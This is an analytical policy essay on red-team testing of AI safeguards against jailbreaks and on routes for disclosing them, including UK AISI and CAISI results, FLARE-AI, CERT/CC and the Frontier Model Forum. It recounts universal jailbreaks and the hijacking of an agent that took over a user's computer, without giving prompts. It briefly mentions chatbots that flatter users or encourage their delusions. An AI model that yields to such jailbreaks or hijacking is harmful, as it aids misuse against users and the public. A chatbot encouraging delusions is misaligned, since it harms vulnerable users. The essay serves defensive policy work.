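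CAISI's best-known finding from 2025 was mostly about conventional security. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could sometimes have used them to take over that computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless. But when it combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent, the full attack worked about half the time.

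OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That speed is impressive but a poor guide to how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed, because this problem involved ordinary software flaws that engineers could repair. OpenAI also had an especially strong reason to act, since the victim would have been its own customer.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full set of biological safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end of the work. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is plausible for someone with one account, but the test can't confirm it, because OpenAI had switched off the bans and a determined attacker might spread the attempts over many accounts.

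### Who publishes the results

When the two companies published their accounts in 2025, UK AISI and NIST issued short statements and referred readers to the companies' posts, so the public learned the details from the companies being tested. Since then, developers have published important results in their system cards, again in their own words.

Institutes have good reason to withhold some test details. OpenAI's public description of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, for example, summarizes an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. But an institute could publish how long a test lasted, which subjects it covered and whether the developer fixed the problem without revealing how to repeat an attack.

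In one of the more informative public accounts from the government side, Davies said that the latest models from different companies might take his team between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak, but he did not name the companies. A customer choosing between models would probably like to know which one took 30 minutes, but naming it might encourage attackers and make the company less willing to let UK AISI test its next model.

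### What the figures mean

Some of the published results look encouraging and others alarming, largely because the tests differed. The main sources are Davies's talk, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and the CNAS brief, which relays Anthropic's results. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI describes UK AISI's test of its cyber safeguards.

| Test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, two unnamed models released six months apart | About 10 minutes for the older model, over seven hours for the newer | A public attack that the team already knew broke the older model |
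| Anthropic's test of its newer classifiers, reported January 2026 | No universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours | CBRN questions only; hours and 198,000 attempts totaled across the testing |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Universal jailbreak after six hours | Expert testers; malicious cyber requests supplied by OpenAI |
| UK AISI, Claude Fable 5, before its June 2026 release | Jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer autonomous tasks within days | Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak |
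| UK AISI, GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | Testers had exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels |

The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is real progress, and Davies says he would have been very happy to know in advance that it would happen. But he calls time a rough measure. The 10 minutes were spent applying an existing attack, so part of the increase reflects the difference between looking up a technique and inventing one. His team had also jailbroken every model it had tried.

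Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, so developers can't count on greater capability to prevent jailbreaks. The models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained about a tenth of the variation in their robustness.

Developers also put more effort into safeguards against some harms than others. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, so a time measured in one subject may be wrong by a factor of 30 in another. This is one reason not to compare Anthropic's 1,700 hours directly with the six hours for GPT-5.5, since the first concerned CBRN weapons and the second cybersecurity.

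The two numbers also measure different things: six hours is how long one expert effort took to succeed, while 1,700 hours is the total time spent on an effort that failed. Many people working separately can spend that long without any of them getting as far as an experienced team would. Anthropic also set a demanding standard for success. The result is good evidence that those testers found the classifiers very hard to beat on the eight test questions, but it doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's success proves that GPT-5.5 had one.

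Attack methods have also improved since Anthropic's test. In February 2026, UK AISI developed an automated method that needs only the model's responses. CNAS thinks this made jailbreaks easier to find again, and cites the results on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 as evidence. The timing is consistent with this, but CNAS doesn't show that UK AISI used the method in those tests. Rerunning Anthropic's experiment with newer attacks would show how much of the January result still holds.

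UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts on its own. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final version worked because the version it received was misconfigured. OpenAI says that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. That is useful, but it doesn't replace a check by the team that found this jailbreak. OpenAI could have corrected the configuration and waited another day or two before the launch.

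UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its tests, a result that is more troubling because OpenAI had prepared so thoroughly. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private organizations also tested the safeguards, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

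Those jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike the ones that sharply reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak. UK AISI expects further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

An outsider would probably need longer than UK AISI did, because UK AISI's testers could see exactly where the defenses were weak. But a criminal group can keep trying for months and needs to succeed only once. The results are therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same safeguards under the same conditions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the older GPT-5.6 family. It bases this claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. The public could judge the claim much better if UK AISI attacked both models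 with the same access and reported how long each took to jailbreak.

### Advice on reports from outsiders

Government teams can test only a few models, and Anthropic argues that public bounties complement them by bringing in many varied reports. In 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which gives advice on running bounty and disclosure programs for safeguard bypasses. Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two agencies started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for disclosing software vulnerabilities. They also drew on UK AISI's tests of frontier models and its experience judging a Gray Swan competition to attack AI agents.

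Infosecurity Magazine lists their main principles. A program should define its scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders to look for more. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. Reproducibility matters especially for AI because a model's answers vary, and an engineer with only a screenshot may be unable to tell what happened.

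The agencies warn that developers first need mature processes for managing security and handling disclosures, or they may mishandle the reports they receive. Sorting and managing reports can also be expensive, and having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer. xAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report is the kind of failure one would expect when a company accepts reports without enough staff to handle them.

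The warning is sensible, but a company could use it as an excuse to put off accepting reports indefinitely. People will find jailbreaks whether or not the company is ready to hear about them. A small program with someone responsible for reading and answering reports would be better than waiting until every process is mature.

The agencies left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, how to mitigate reported weaknesses, what incentives to offer, and how public a program should be. They also asked whether companies could cooperate in handling attacks that work across several models, and whether other areas of cybersecurity had useful methods to borrow. The draft severity scales of 2026 address how to judge severity. Programs still differ in their incentives and openness, including Anthropic's own two.

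### The American agreements and Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these build on earlier partnerships and allow testing before and after a model's release, including in classified settings. Staff from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists.

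CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Not all of these tested safeguards, because developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the models' capabilities. Such a test shows how much damage a perfect jailbreak could do, which is essential for judging severity, but not how hard that jailbreak would be to find.

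The agreements could matter most at Google and xAI, which exclude jailbreaks from their public vulnerability programs. If CAISI finds a jailbreak in one of their models, it at least has an established contact at the company, which an independent researcher may not have.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. The government had therefore settled most of the text before the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak, which may help explain why the order does not mention jailbreaks.

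Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early.

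The government can access the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to those other partners, rather than before the public release. If Anthropic had used this framework for Mythos 5, officials could have examined the model before the first companies in Project Glasswing received it. Thirty days would be enough to test safeguards usefully, since UK AISI broke some models' safeguards within hours. But the order calls for measuring capabilities and does not require anyone to test safeguards.

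CAISI's role in this is uncertain. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It provides for consultation with the Commerce Department through the director of NIST but does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described a month earlier as the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing.

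Section 3 also prohibits using it to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance system for new models. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Fable 5. The two actions are legally compatible because the prohibition applies only to section 3, and the department relied on export control law. The order therefore does not guarantee that developers can release models without the government's permission.

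Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, with volunteers from the AI industry and critical infrastructure. If a researcher jailbreaks a model and uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's software, the flaw falls within the clearinghouse's scope, but the order provides no place to report the jailbreak.

Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July, appears to be this clearinghouse. It is harder to tell how far the agencies have carried out section 3, because a classified process for measuring capabilities would produce little public evidence even if it were working well.

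### The price of consent

Voluntary testing has given government testers deep access that would be hard to compel. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to make its engineers explain their defenses every week, share half-finished prototypes and build special versions for the testers. Some results have been unflattering, and OpenAI published the failures of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 when it could presumably have described the work more vaguely.

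The drawback is that the developer controls the test. It decides which models to submit, when, and with what access, and it can launch before the testers have finished. OpenAI supplied the requests that UK AISI used against GPT-5.5 and released the model without UK AISI confirming that the repair had worked. A company that disliked its results could offer less access next time. Companies with the weakest safeguards most need testing but may be the least likely to agree to it, because they have the most to lose from a rigorous test.

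Government pressure can make testing less voluntary without making it more reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security has reminded companies that it has tools to limit the models of those that don't participate, which gives developers a reason to take part. But after the Fable 5 suspension, a company may be less candid with testers if it thinks a bad result could lead to an order against its product.

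OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen CAISI. It has an interest in this because it hopes for a single national regime and already works with the institute. But its argument that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access is still strong, particularly for tests that involve classified information.

Mandatory outside evaluation would take some of these choices away from developers, but the institutes could get better terms without it. Before a test begins, the developer could agree to let the institute publish which subjects the test covered, what access the testers had, how much time they needed, and whether they checked the version that went on sale. The developer could still refuse the test, but it could no longer decide how to describe the results.

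## Sending one report to everyone affected: FLARE-AI, CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes models from three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. She was testing Alder's model, so she reports the jailbreak to Alder, which fixes it. Nobody tells Birch or Cedar, so their models stay vulnerable.

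This can easily happen because each developer runs its own reporting channel, and there is little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors. To warn all three companies, the researcher has to find each one's channel and fill in a separate form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organizations about one flaw could take a day or more. The researcher may not even know that the other models are vulnerable. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking every other vendor for the same weakness.

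### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors published a plan for getting such reports to everyone who could act on them. Reporters would use a standard form, developers would run broader disclosure programs, and a new coordination center would pass reports on (summarized in Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*).

The form would record the system, the time, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. If the fault is in a model's answers, the reporter would also state how often it occurs, because those answers vary. If Birch's engineers know that the jailbreak worked in 40 of the researcher's 50 attempts, three failures in a row suggest that their setup differs from hers. If it worked in only 5 of 50, they could easily see three failures even with the same setup.

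The disclosure programs would cover safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities, and developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate. They want an interface where researchers can report anonymously and stay in touch with the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. They recommend the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence, all of which had staff or affiliates who helped write the plan.

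The coordination center would work out who needs to see each report. That could include the developers of similar models, companies that host models or build apps on them, government agencies and eventually the public. A researcher can't easily do this alone, because many companies build a model into their products without advertising it. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

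The standard form came first. Anyone can start using it, but a center needs staff, money and enough authority that developers take its deadlines seriously.

### The audit behind FLARE-AI

Longpre and several of his co-authors later built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting flaws in any AI system, and released it on July 1, 2026. They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, including forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, the bounty platform 0DIN, and several databases of AI incidents. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, identifies five problems and explains how the tool addresses them.

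| Problem | What the audit found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| Scope is unclear | Some systems take only vulnerabilities, others only incidents, and they classify harms differently | Accepts flaws of every kind |
| Forms collect different information | One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while MITRE's has 53 | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
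| Reports stay with the first recipient | Four of the 12 systems have no process for sharing reports | Prepares one report for many recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Directs the reporter to the authorities and refuses the material |

The fourth problem is worse than the count suggests, because a system passed that test if it had any process for sharing reports, whether or not anyone used it. The audit also found that only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to soon. Recipients said they badly need this information to decide what to fix first.

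The designers examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so their review did not cover Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program, which explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected developers about a jailbreak.

Between June and August 2025, the designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The largest group was 14 academics, followed by nine people from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

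Reporters wanted a short form, but recipients wanted detail. Developers pointed out that a report about "Claude" could concern any of several models, versions and modes, accessed through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. An engineer has to know which combination failed. FLARE-AI therefore shows reporters only the questions relevant to their case and makes most answers optional.

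The designers also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after a complaint. Reporters might have read the original as asking them to confess, since testing a model for harmful answers often breaches the developer's terms.

The consultation is good evidence that the form collects what recipients need. It doesn't show that more people will report flaws, or that developers will fix them faster, and the designers leave both questions to future research.

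### Filling in a report

The researcher with the pathogen jailbreak would first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She would answer no, yes and no, so the website would treat her case as a vulnerability report.

She then names the affected models, gives the time, describes the flaw and selects the kinds of harm it could cause. She can add steps to reproduce the jailbreak, how often it works, supporting files, and session identifiers that let a developer find the conversation in its own logs. She can also leave contact details and say whether and when she plans to publish.

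The result is a file in a standard format that recipients' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list where the website has preselected the developers of the models she named. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of the report.

The form has a gap in cases like hers, because its designers describe special handling only for child sexual abuse material. A researcher who attached a model's detailed answers about a pathogen could send them to a dozen organizations, most of which don't need to see them. The designers plan to give incident databases only public information and developers the full technical details, which would help. But the safest approach would be to warn people filing reports about weapons information at the start, as the form already does for abuse material.

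FLARE-AI also does much less than the center Longpre and his co-authors proposed. It delivers a report but doesn't set an embargo. The researcher can write that she will publish within 30 days, but none of the recipients has agreed to that, and Cedar might want 90. She would have to negotiate with three companies at once, unless CERT/CC took over.

### CERT/CC's part, and the trouble with CVE numbers

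FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses for software vulnerability reports. Greg Strom, an engineer at CERT/CC's parent institute, worked on the connection. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team will review each report that arrives this way. If a report warrants it, they will arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that have built the model into their products. McIlvenny says they can also issue CVE numbers and Vulnerability Notes.

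CERT/CC was already handling jailbreaks before FLARE-AI, so the university exaggerated in its announcement when it claimed that the AI community had no formal way to send one report to everyone affected. In January 2025, CERT/CC published a note about one jailbreak, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. In April it published a second, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which covered several companies' products and included a statement from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that it would keep improving its model's protections. FLARE-AI therefore makes an existing route easier to find and use.

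Both notes also outline how the jailbreaks work, which readers of a software advisory expect because it helps them protect their systems. The notes would be a bad precedent for an advisory on the pathogen jailbreak if an outline were enough to reproduce it.

CERT/CC may also lack the staff to take every case. Participants at a July 2026 meeting about AI and the CVE catalog said their vulnerability work had increased sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). FLARE-AI could add to the load because it makes it easy to send one report to 12 organizations, and a report that isn't serious could waste time at all of them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, warns in Knight (2026), *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that reporting schemes have to cope with large numbers of reports, many of them not serious.

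If CERT/CC does accept a jailbreak report, a CVE number may not be much use. Customers of a model that runs on the developer's computers have no patch to install, and the number may soon refer to a version of the model that no longer exists.

Under the CVE catalog's rules, an organization that assigns CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the fault is in a cloud service or an AI system. If it declines for another reason, a different organization may be able to assign the number. The difficulty is deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. According to CVE Board minutes, the board's AI working group thinks most problems arise in applications built on models rather than in the models themselves. The group's draft guidance covers prompt injection, among other things, and the board discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

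Developers can assign some CVE numbers themselves. OpenAI has a policy for doing so and promises to list its confirmed CVEs on a public page. But it excludes jailbreaks from its public bug bounties, so it may not consider them eligible for CVE numbers.

A CVE number would work better for a model with open weights. A published copy of the weights doesn't change, so the number would always refer to the same thing. A company running that copy could look up the number and add its own safeguards.

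For hosted models, the main benefit of numbering a jailbreak is that everyone can call it by the same name. Without a shared name, Alder, Birch and Cedar could take a week to realize they were discussing the same technique. A Vulnerability Note can provide that name without a CVE number, since each note has its own identifier and the April 2025 note covered several services under one. If CERT/CC also gave the date it tested each model, readers would know how far to trust an old entry.

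### What worked at launch

When FLARE-AI opened in July 2026, visitors could fill in the form, download the report and browse the list of other reporting systems. Users who selected recipients got a list of them with the report, but delivery was mostly a demonstration because the website could send reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to accept them. Zhu and colleagues said they were still working with developers, coordinators and incident databases to connect the rest.

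*FLARE-AI* describes a system that automatically sends reports to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and mentions that several organizations have committed to connect to it. This makes the system sound more finished than it does in the launch announcement, which is the better guide to what a visitor could do in July.

A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said the tool sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process but is still at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to engage. Neither the launch announcement nor Carnegie Mellon's gives figures for reports delivered or flaws fixed. In July 2026, the researcher with the pathogen jailbreak would have been wise to download her report and also contact each developer herself.

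Even if every connection worked, FLARE-AI would only solve the problem of where to send a report. A developer that ignores jailbreaks reported by email can also ignore reports sent through FLARE-AI. CERT/CC's involvement is valuable because it can disclose the flaw publicly if the company doesn't respond.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The largest American developers already have a way to warn one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to share information about serious risks from their models. Testifying on the Forum's behalf in June 2026, its director, Chris Meserole, named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). SpaceXAI and DeepSeek are not among them.

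The agreement covers vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as information about particular attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted purposes, which include improving safeguards, testing models and detecting misuse. These limits probably make members more willing to share. Alder might hesitate to give Birch a working attack on Alder's model if Birch could show it to Alder's customers. Because the members are competitors, the Forum also built legal protections for intellectual property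 and antitrust compliance.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks as well as improved safety procedures. Peng and colleagues found that a developer could block most attacks of a known type after seeing one successful example, so these collections might help Birch protect its model before anyone attacked it.

Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it hasn't reported how many jailbreaks members shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or how many other members then fixed their models. The full agreement doesn't seem to be public either, but the best evidence for that is weak. It is an online comment in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, whose writer couldn't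 find out whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Publishing this seems to pose no security problem, because an attacker would learn very little from a report that members had shared, say, 60 jailbreaks in a year and fixed most of them within a month.

The agreement also excludes non-members, including independent researchers, although a member that receives a researcher's report could pass it on. In its February update, the Forum said it planned a trial of sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Until Cedar joins such a trial, it depends on someone else to warn it.

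Governments are also outside the agreement. The Forum is exploring how to share information with them, but it argues that sharing among companies should not trigger a legal duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That fear is reasonable after the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but the argument also suits companies that would prefer regulators to hear less. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by basing any duty to report on how serious a jailbreak is. Alder would then have to report a serious jailbreak whether or not it had told Birch, so it could not avoid the duty by withholding the information from Birch.

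### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party organization that would combine the openness of FLARE-AI with the Forum's access to developers. It would check who submitters are, have them sign a narrower NDA than developers now use, and accept their jailbreak reports all year. It would grade each jailbreak against one rubric, written with help from all the frontier developers, and ask outside specialists to check whether a model's dangerous answers were correct.

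The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. It could also help developers share fixes, for example by hosting data for training their classifiers. Once the embargo ended, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long each took to fix.

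Grading before notifying developers would be a mistake in urgent cases. If specialists need two weeks to check the answers about the pathogen, all three models remain exposed in the meantime. The clearinghouse could warn the developers first and finish grading while the developers work on a fix.

The clearinghouse would also have to find out which models a jailbreak affects. The researcher may have tried only one, so the clearinghouse would need staff to test the technique on the others and permission to do so without losing its accounts. This testing is probably the most useful thing it could do that FLARE-AI can't.

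The statistics could mislead, because a model that attracts twice as many researchers will probably have more reported jailbreaks, even if it is safer. Time to fix is a fairer comparison, though some jailbreaks are much harder to fix than others.

A collection of working jailbreaks could attract thieves. *FLARE-AI* acknowledges this risk, and the system avoids much of it by not storing reports on its own server. But every recipient of a report still has a copy, and a clearinghouse would almost certainly need to keep some to test new models and train classifiers.

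The danger of a theft depends on what is stolen. If simple public methods already produce hundreds of universal jailbreaks, as in the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, one more is of little use to a thief. A rare technique that still works on several models is much more valuable, and a verified set of answers about pathogens could be dangerous long after every developer had blocked the prompt. The clearinghouse could therefore delete the answers once specialists had checked them, and keep the prompts on a system without internet access. Forum members already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so thieves would have a target even without a clearinghouse.

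Getting developers to take part is a bigger problem. The clearinghouse needs their money, their help with the rubric and their cooperation in fixing models. A company with weak safeguards has reason to stay away, since the published statistics would embarrass it. If only careful companies joined, those with weak safeguards would avoid being compared with them. The clearinghouse could also be reluctant to publish bad results about the developers that fund it, unless they committed several years' funding in advance.

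CERT/CC faced a similar problem with software companies, and it publishes without their cooperation. A clearinghouse could do the same with its statistics, since it doesn't need Cedar's consent to report that Cedar left a serious jailbreak open for 80 days. But it couldn't safely publish the pathogen jailbreak itself, so it would have less leverage over Cedar than CERT/CC has over a maker of image software.

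According to Knight, a House bill introduced in June 2026 would have NIST set standards for reporting AI flaws and run a central database of them. Government backing might address Chowdhury's other concern, that a group of researchers lacks authority, but the database would be another collection of flaws to protect.

### Who hears about the pathogen jailbreak, and when

In the table, day 0 is the day the researcher submits her report, except in the Forum's case, where it is the day Alder's own staff find the same jailbreak. Alder and Birch belong to the Forum, but Cedar doesn't. The FLARE-AI row assumes that delivery works fully, though it did not at launch.

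| Route | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's bounty, with an NDA | Day 0 | If Alder tells it | If Alder tells it | If Alder tells it | If Alder consents |
| FLARE-AI | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0, if she selects an agency | When she publishes, or about day 45 if CERT/CC takes the case |
| Forum agreement | Day 0 | When Alder shares it | Not through the Forum | Not through the Forum | Not through the Forum |
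| Proposed clearinghouse | After intake and grading | Same day as Alder | Same day as Alder | Same day as Alder | After the embargo |

The first and third routes can overlap. If Alder's NDA resembles Anthropic's, Alder is allowed to share what the researcher submits, even though she isn't. Birch might then hear about the jailbreak through the Forum within a week. The researcher wouldn't know whether anyone had warned Birch, and she still couldn't safely tell Cedar.

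She also has to choose early, because once she has signed Alder's NDA and submitted the jailbreak, sending the same report through FLARE-AI could breach the agreement. Alder's bounty may pay tens of thousands of dollars, while FLARE-AI itself pays nothing, so she has a financial reason to choose the route that guarantees a warning only to Alder. The clearinghouse's shared bounty or an exception in Alder's NDA for telling other affected developers would remove that conflict.

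The three companies may fix the jailbreak at different times, even if they all hear about it on the same day. Suppose Alder and Birch block it by day 20, but Cedar hasn't replied by day 45. If CERT/CC publishes a description, it may help people attack Cedar's model. If it waits, Cedar has no reason to hurry, and Cedar's customers won't know about the risk. CERT/CC could name the three developers and say which two have fixed the problem, but leave out the technique. Attackers would then know that Cedar's model was worth attacking, but they would still have to find the jailbreak themselves.

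## What researchers and evaluators publish, and when

The researcher who found the pathogen jailbreak has reported it to Alder, Birch and Cedar, but she still has to decide what to tell everyone else. She has four main choices.

| Choice | What defenders get | What attackers get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Anyone can test a model for the weakness and check her claim | A working attack on every model that is still vulnerable |
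| Publish the result without the prompts | Customers learn which models are weak | A target, and perhaps a hint about the method |
| Share the details with vetted readers | Developers and government testers can reproduce the attack | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Stay silent | Only what she has already told the developers | Nothing, but anyone who finds the jailbreak independently may have longer to use it |

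Publishing the prompts is most useful when a researcher can't identify everyone who needs a warning. A company that has built Cedar's model into its product without disclosing it could try the attack the same day. A criminal could too, and the researcher can't withdraw the prompts once they are public. Publishing nothing avoids that risk but puts no pressure on Cedar to fix its model.

An evaluator can also give different readers different amounts of detail. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, recommends this approach. Its default is transparency, but it warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Developers and trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive the full method. The public should still learn the purpose of the test, which version of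 the model the evaluator tested, how uncertain the results are, and whether the evaluator has a conflict of interest.

Evaluators can easily omit a result's uncertainty, even though it can change what the result means. In ISED's example, a model succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent for its success rate. If a jailbreak worked on 83 of 100 requests to Alder's model and 87 of 100 to Birch's, customers would therefore have little reason to think Alder's was safer.

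The main drawback of withholding details is that most readers have to trust the researcher. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, reduces this problem by keeping two sets of evidence. The public set contains the scoring rules and edited prompts. Peer reviewers and affected developers can get the full transcripts in confidence. He also offers them a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the restricted files. If anyone later changes a file, the code no longer matches, so an auditor can confirm that everyone received the same evidence. The code can't show whether the evidence was sound, but the reviewers can judge that themselves.

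### Transluce's policy and AEF-1

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, Transluce generally tells developers about security vulnerabilities before it tells the public, but it does not promise them advance notice of behavioral flaws.

A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could be used by attackers to cause concrete harm in the near term, and has a feasible technical fix. Transluce thinks only a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards qualify. These include severe weaknesses related to hacking or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks, which attackers could use for such purposes. The pathogen jailbreak could therefore qualify even if it worked on no other subject.

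Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioral flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful answers to people with mental health problems. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages its users' delusions, for example, publishing immediately lets worried families switch to another product and gives attackers almost no useful information, while a delay might mostly protect the developer's sales.

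Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix. If jailbreaks are as hard to fix as Google argues, they might not meet that definition, and Google could lose its right to advance notice. Transluce mostly avoids this problem by naming universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but a developer that wants advance notice still has a reason not to insist that jailbreaks are unfixable.

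Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days after telling the developer before it publishes a security vulnerability in a publicly available system. This is longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days but shorter than the 90 days common in software security. Transluce and the developer can agree on an extension if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce may also warn those companies and the platforms that host the affected model.

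Even at the deadline, Transluce may withhold details that would help attackers more than defenders, such as instructions for making biological weapons. In the pathogen case, the public might learn on day 60 that Cedar's model was vulnerable, but not how to exploit it. Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts, even from the developer, so that it can later test whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the prompts it had seen.

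Transluce designed the policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, issued the standard. Transluce hosted the Forum's public launch, according to its event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, so it has a stake in the standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits version 1 of the standard to Conrad Stosz and colleagues and dates its latest update to December 4, 2025.

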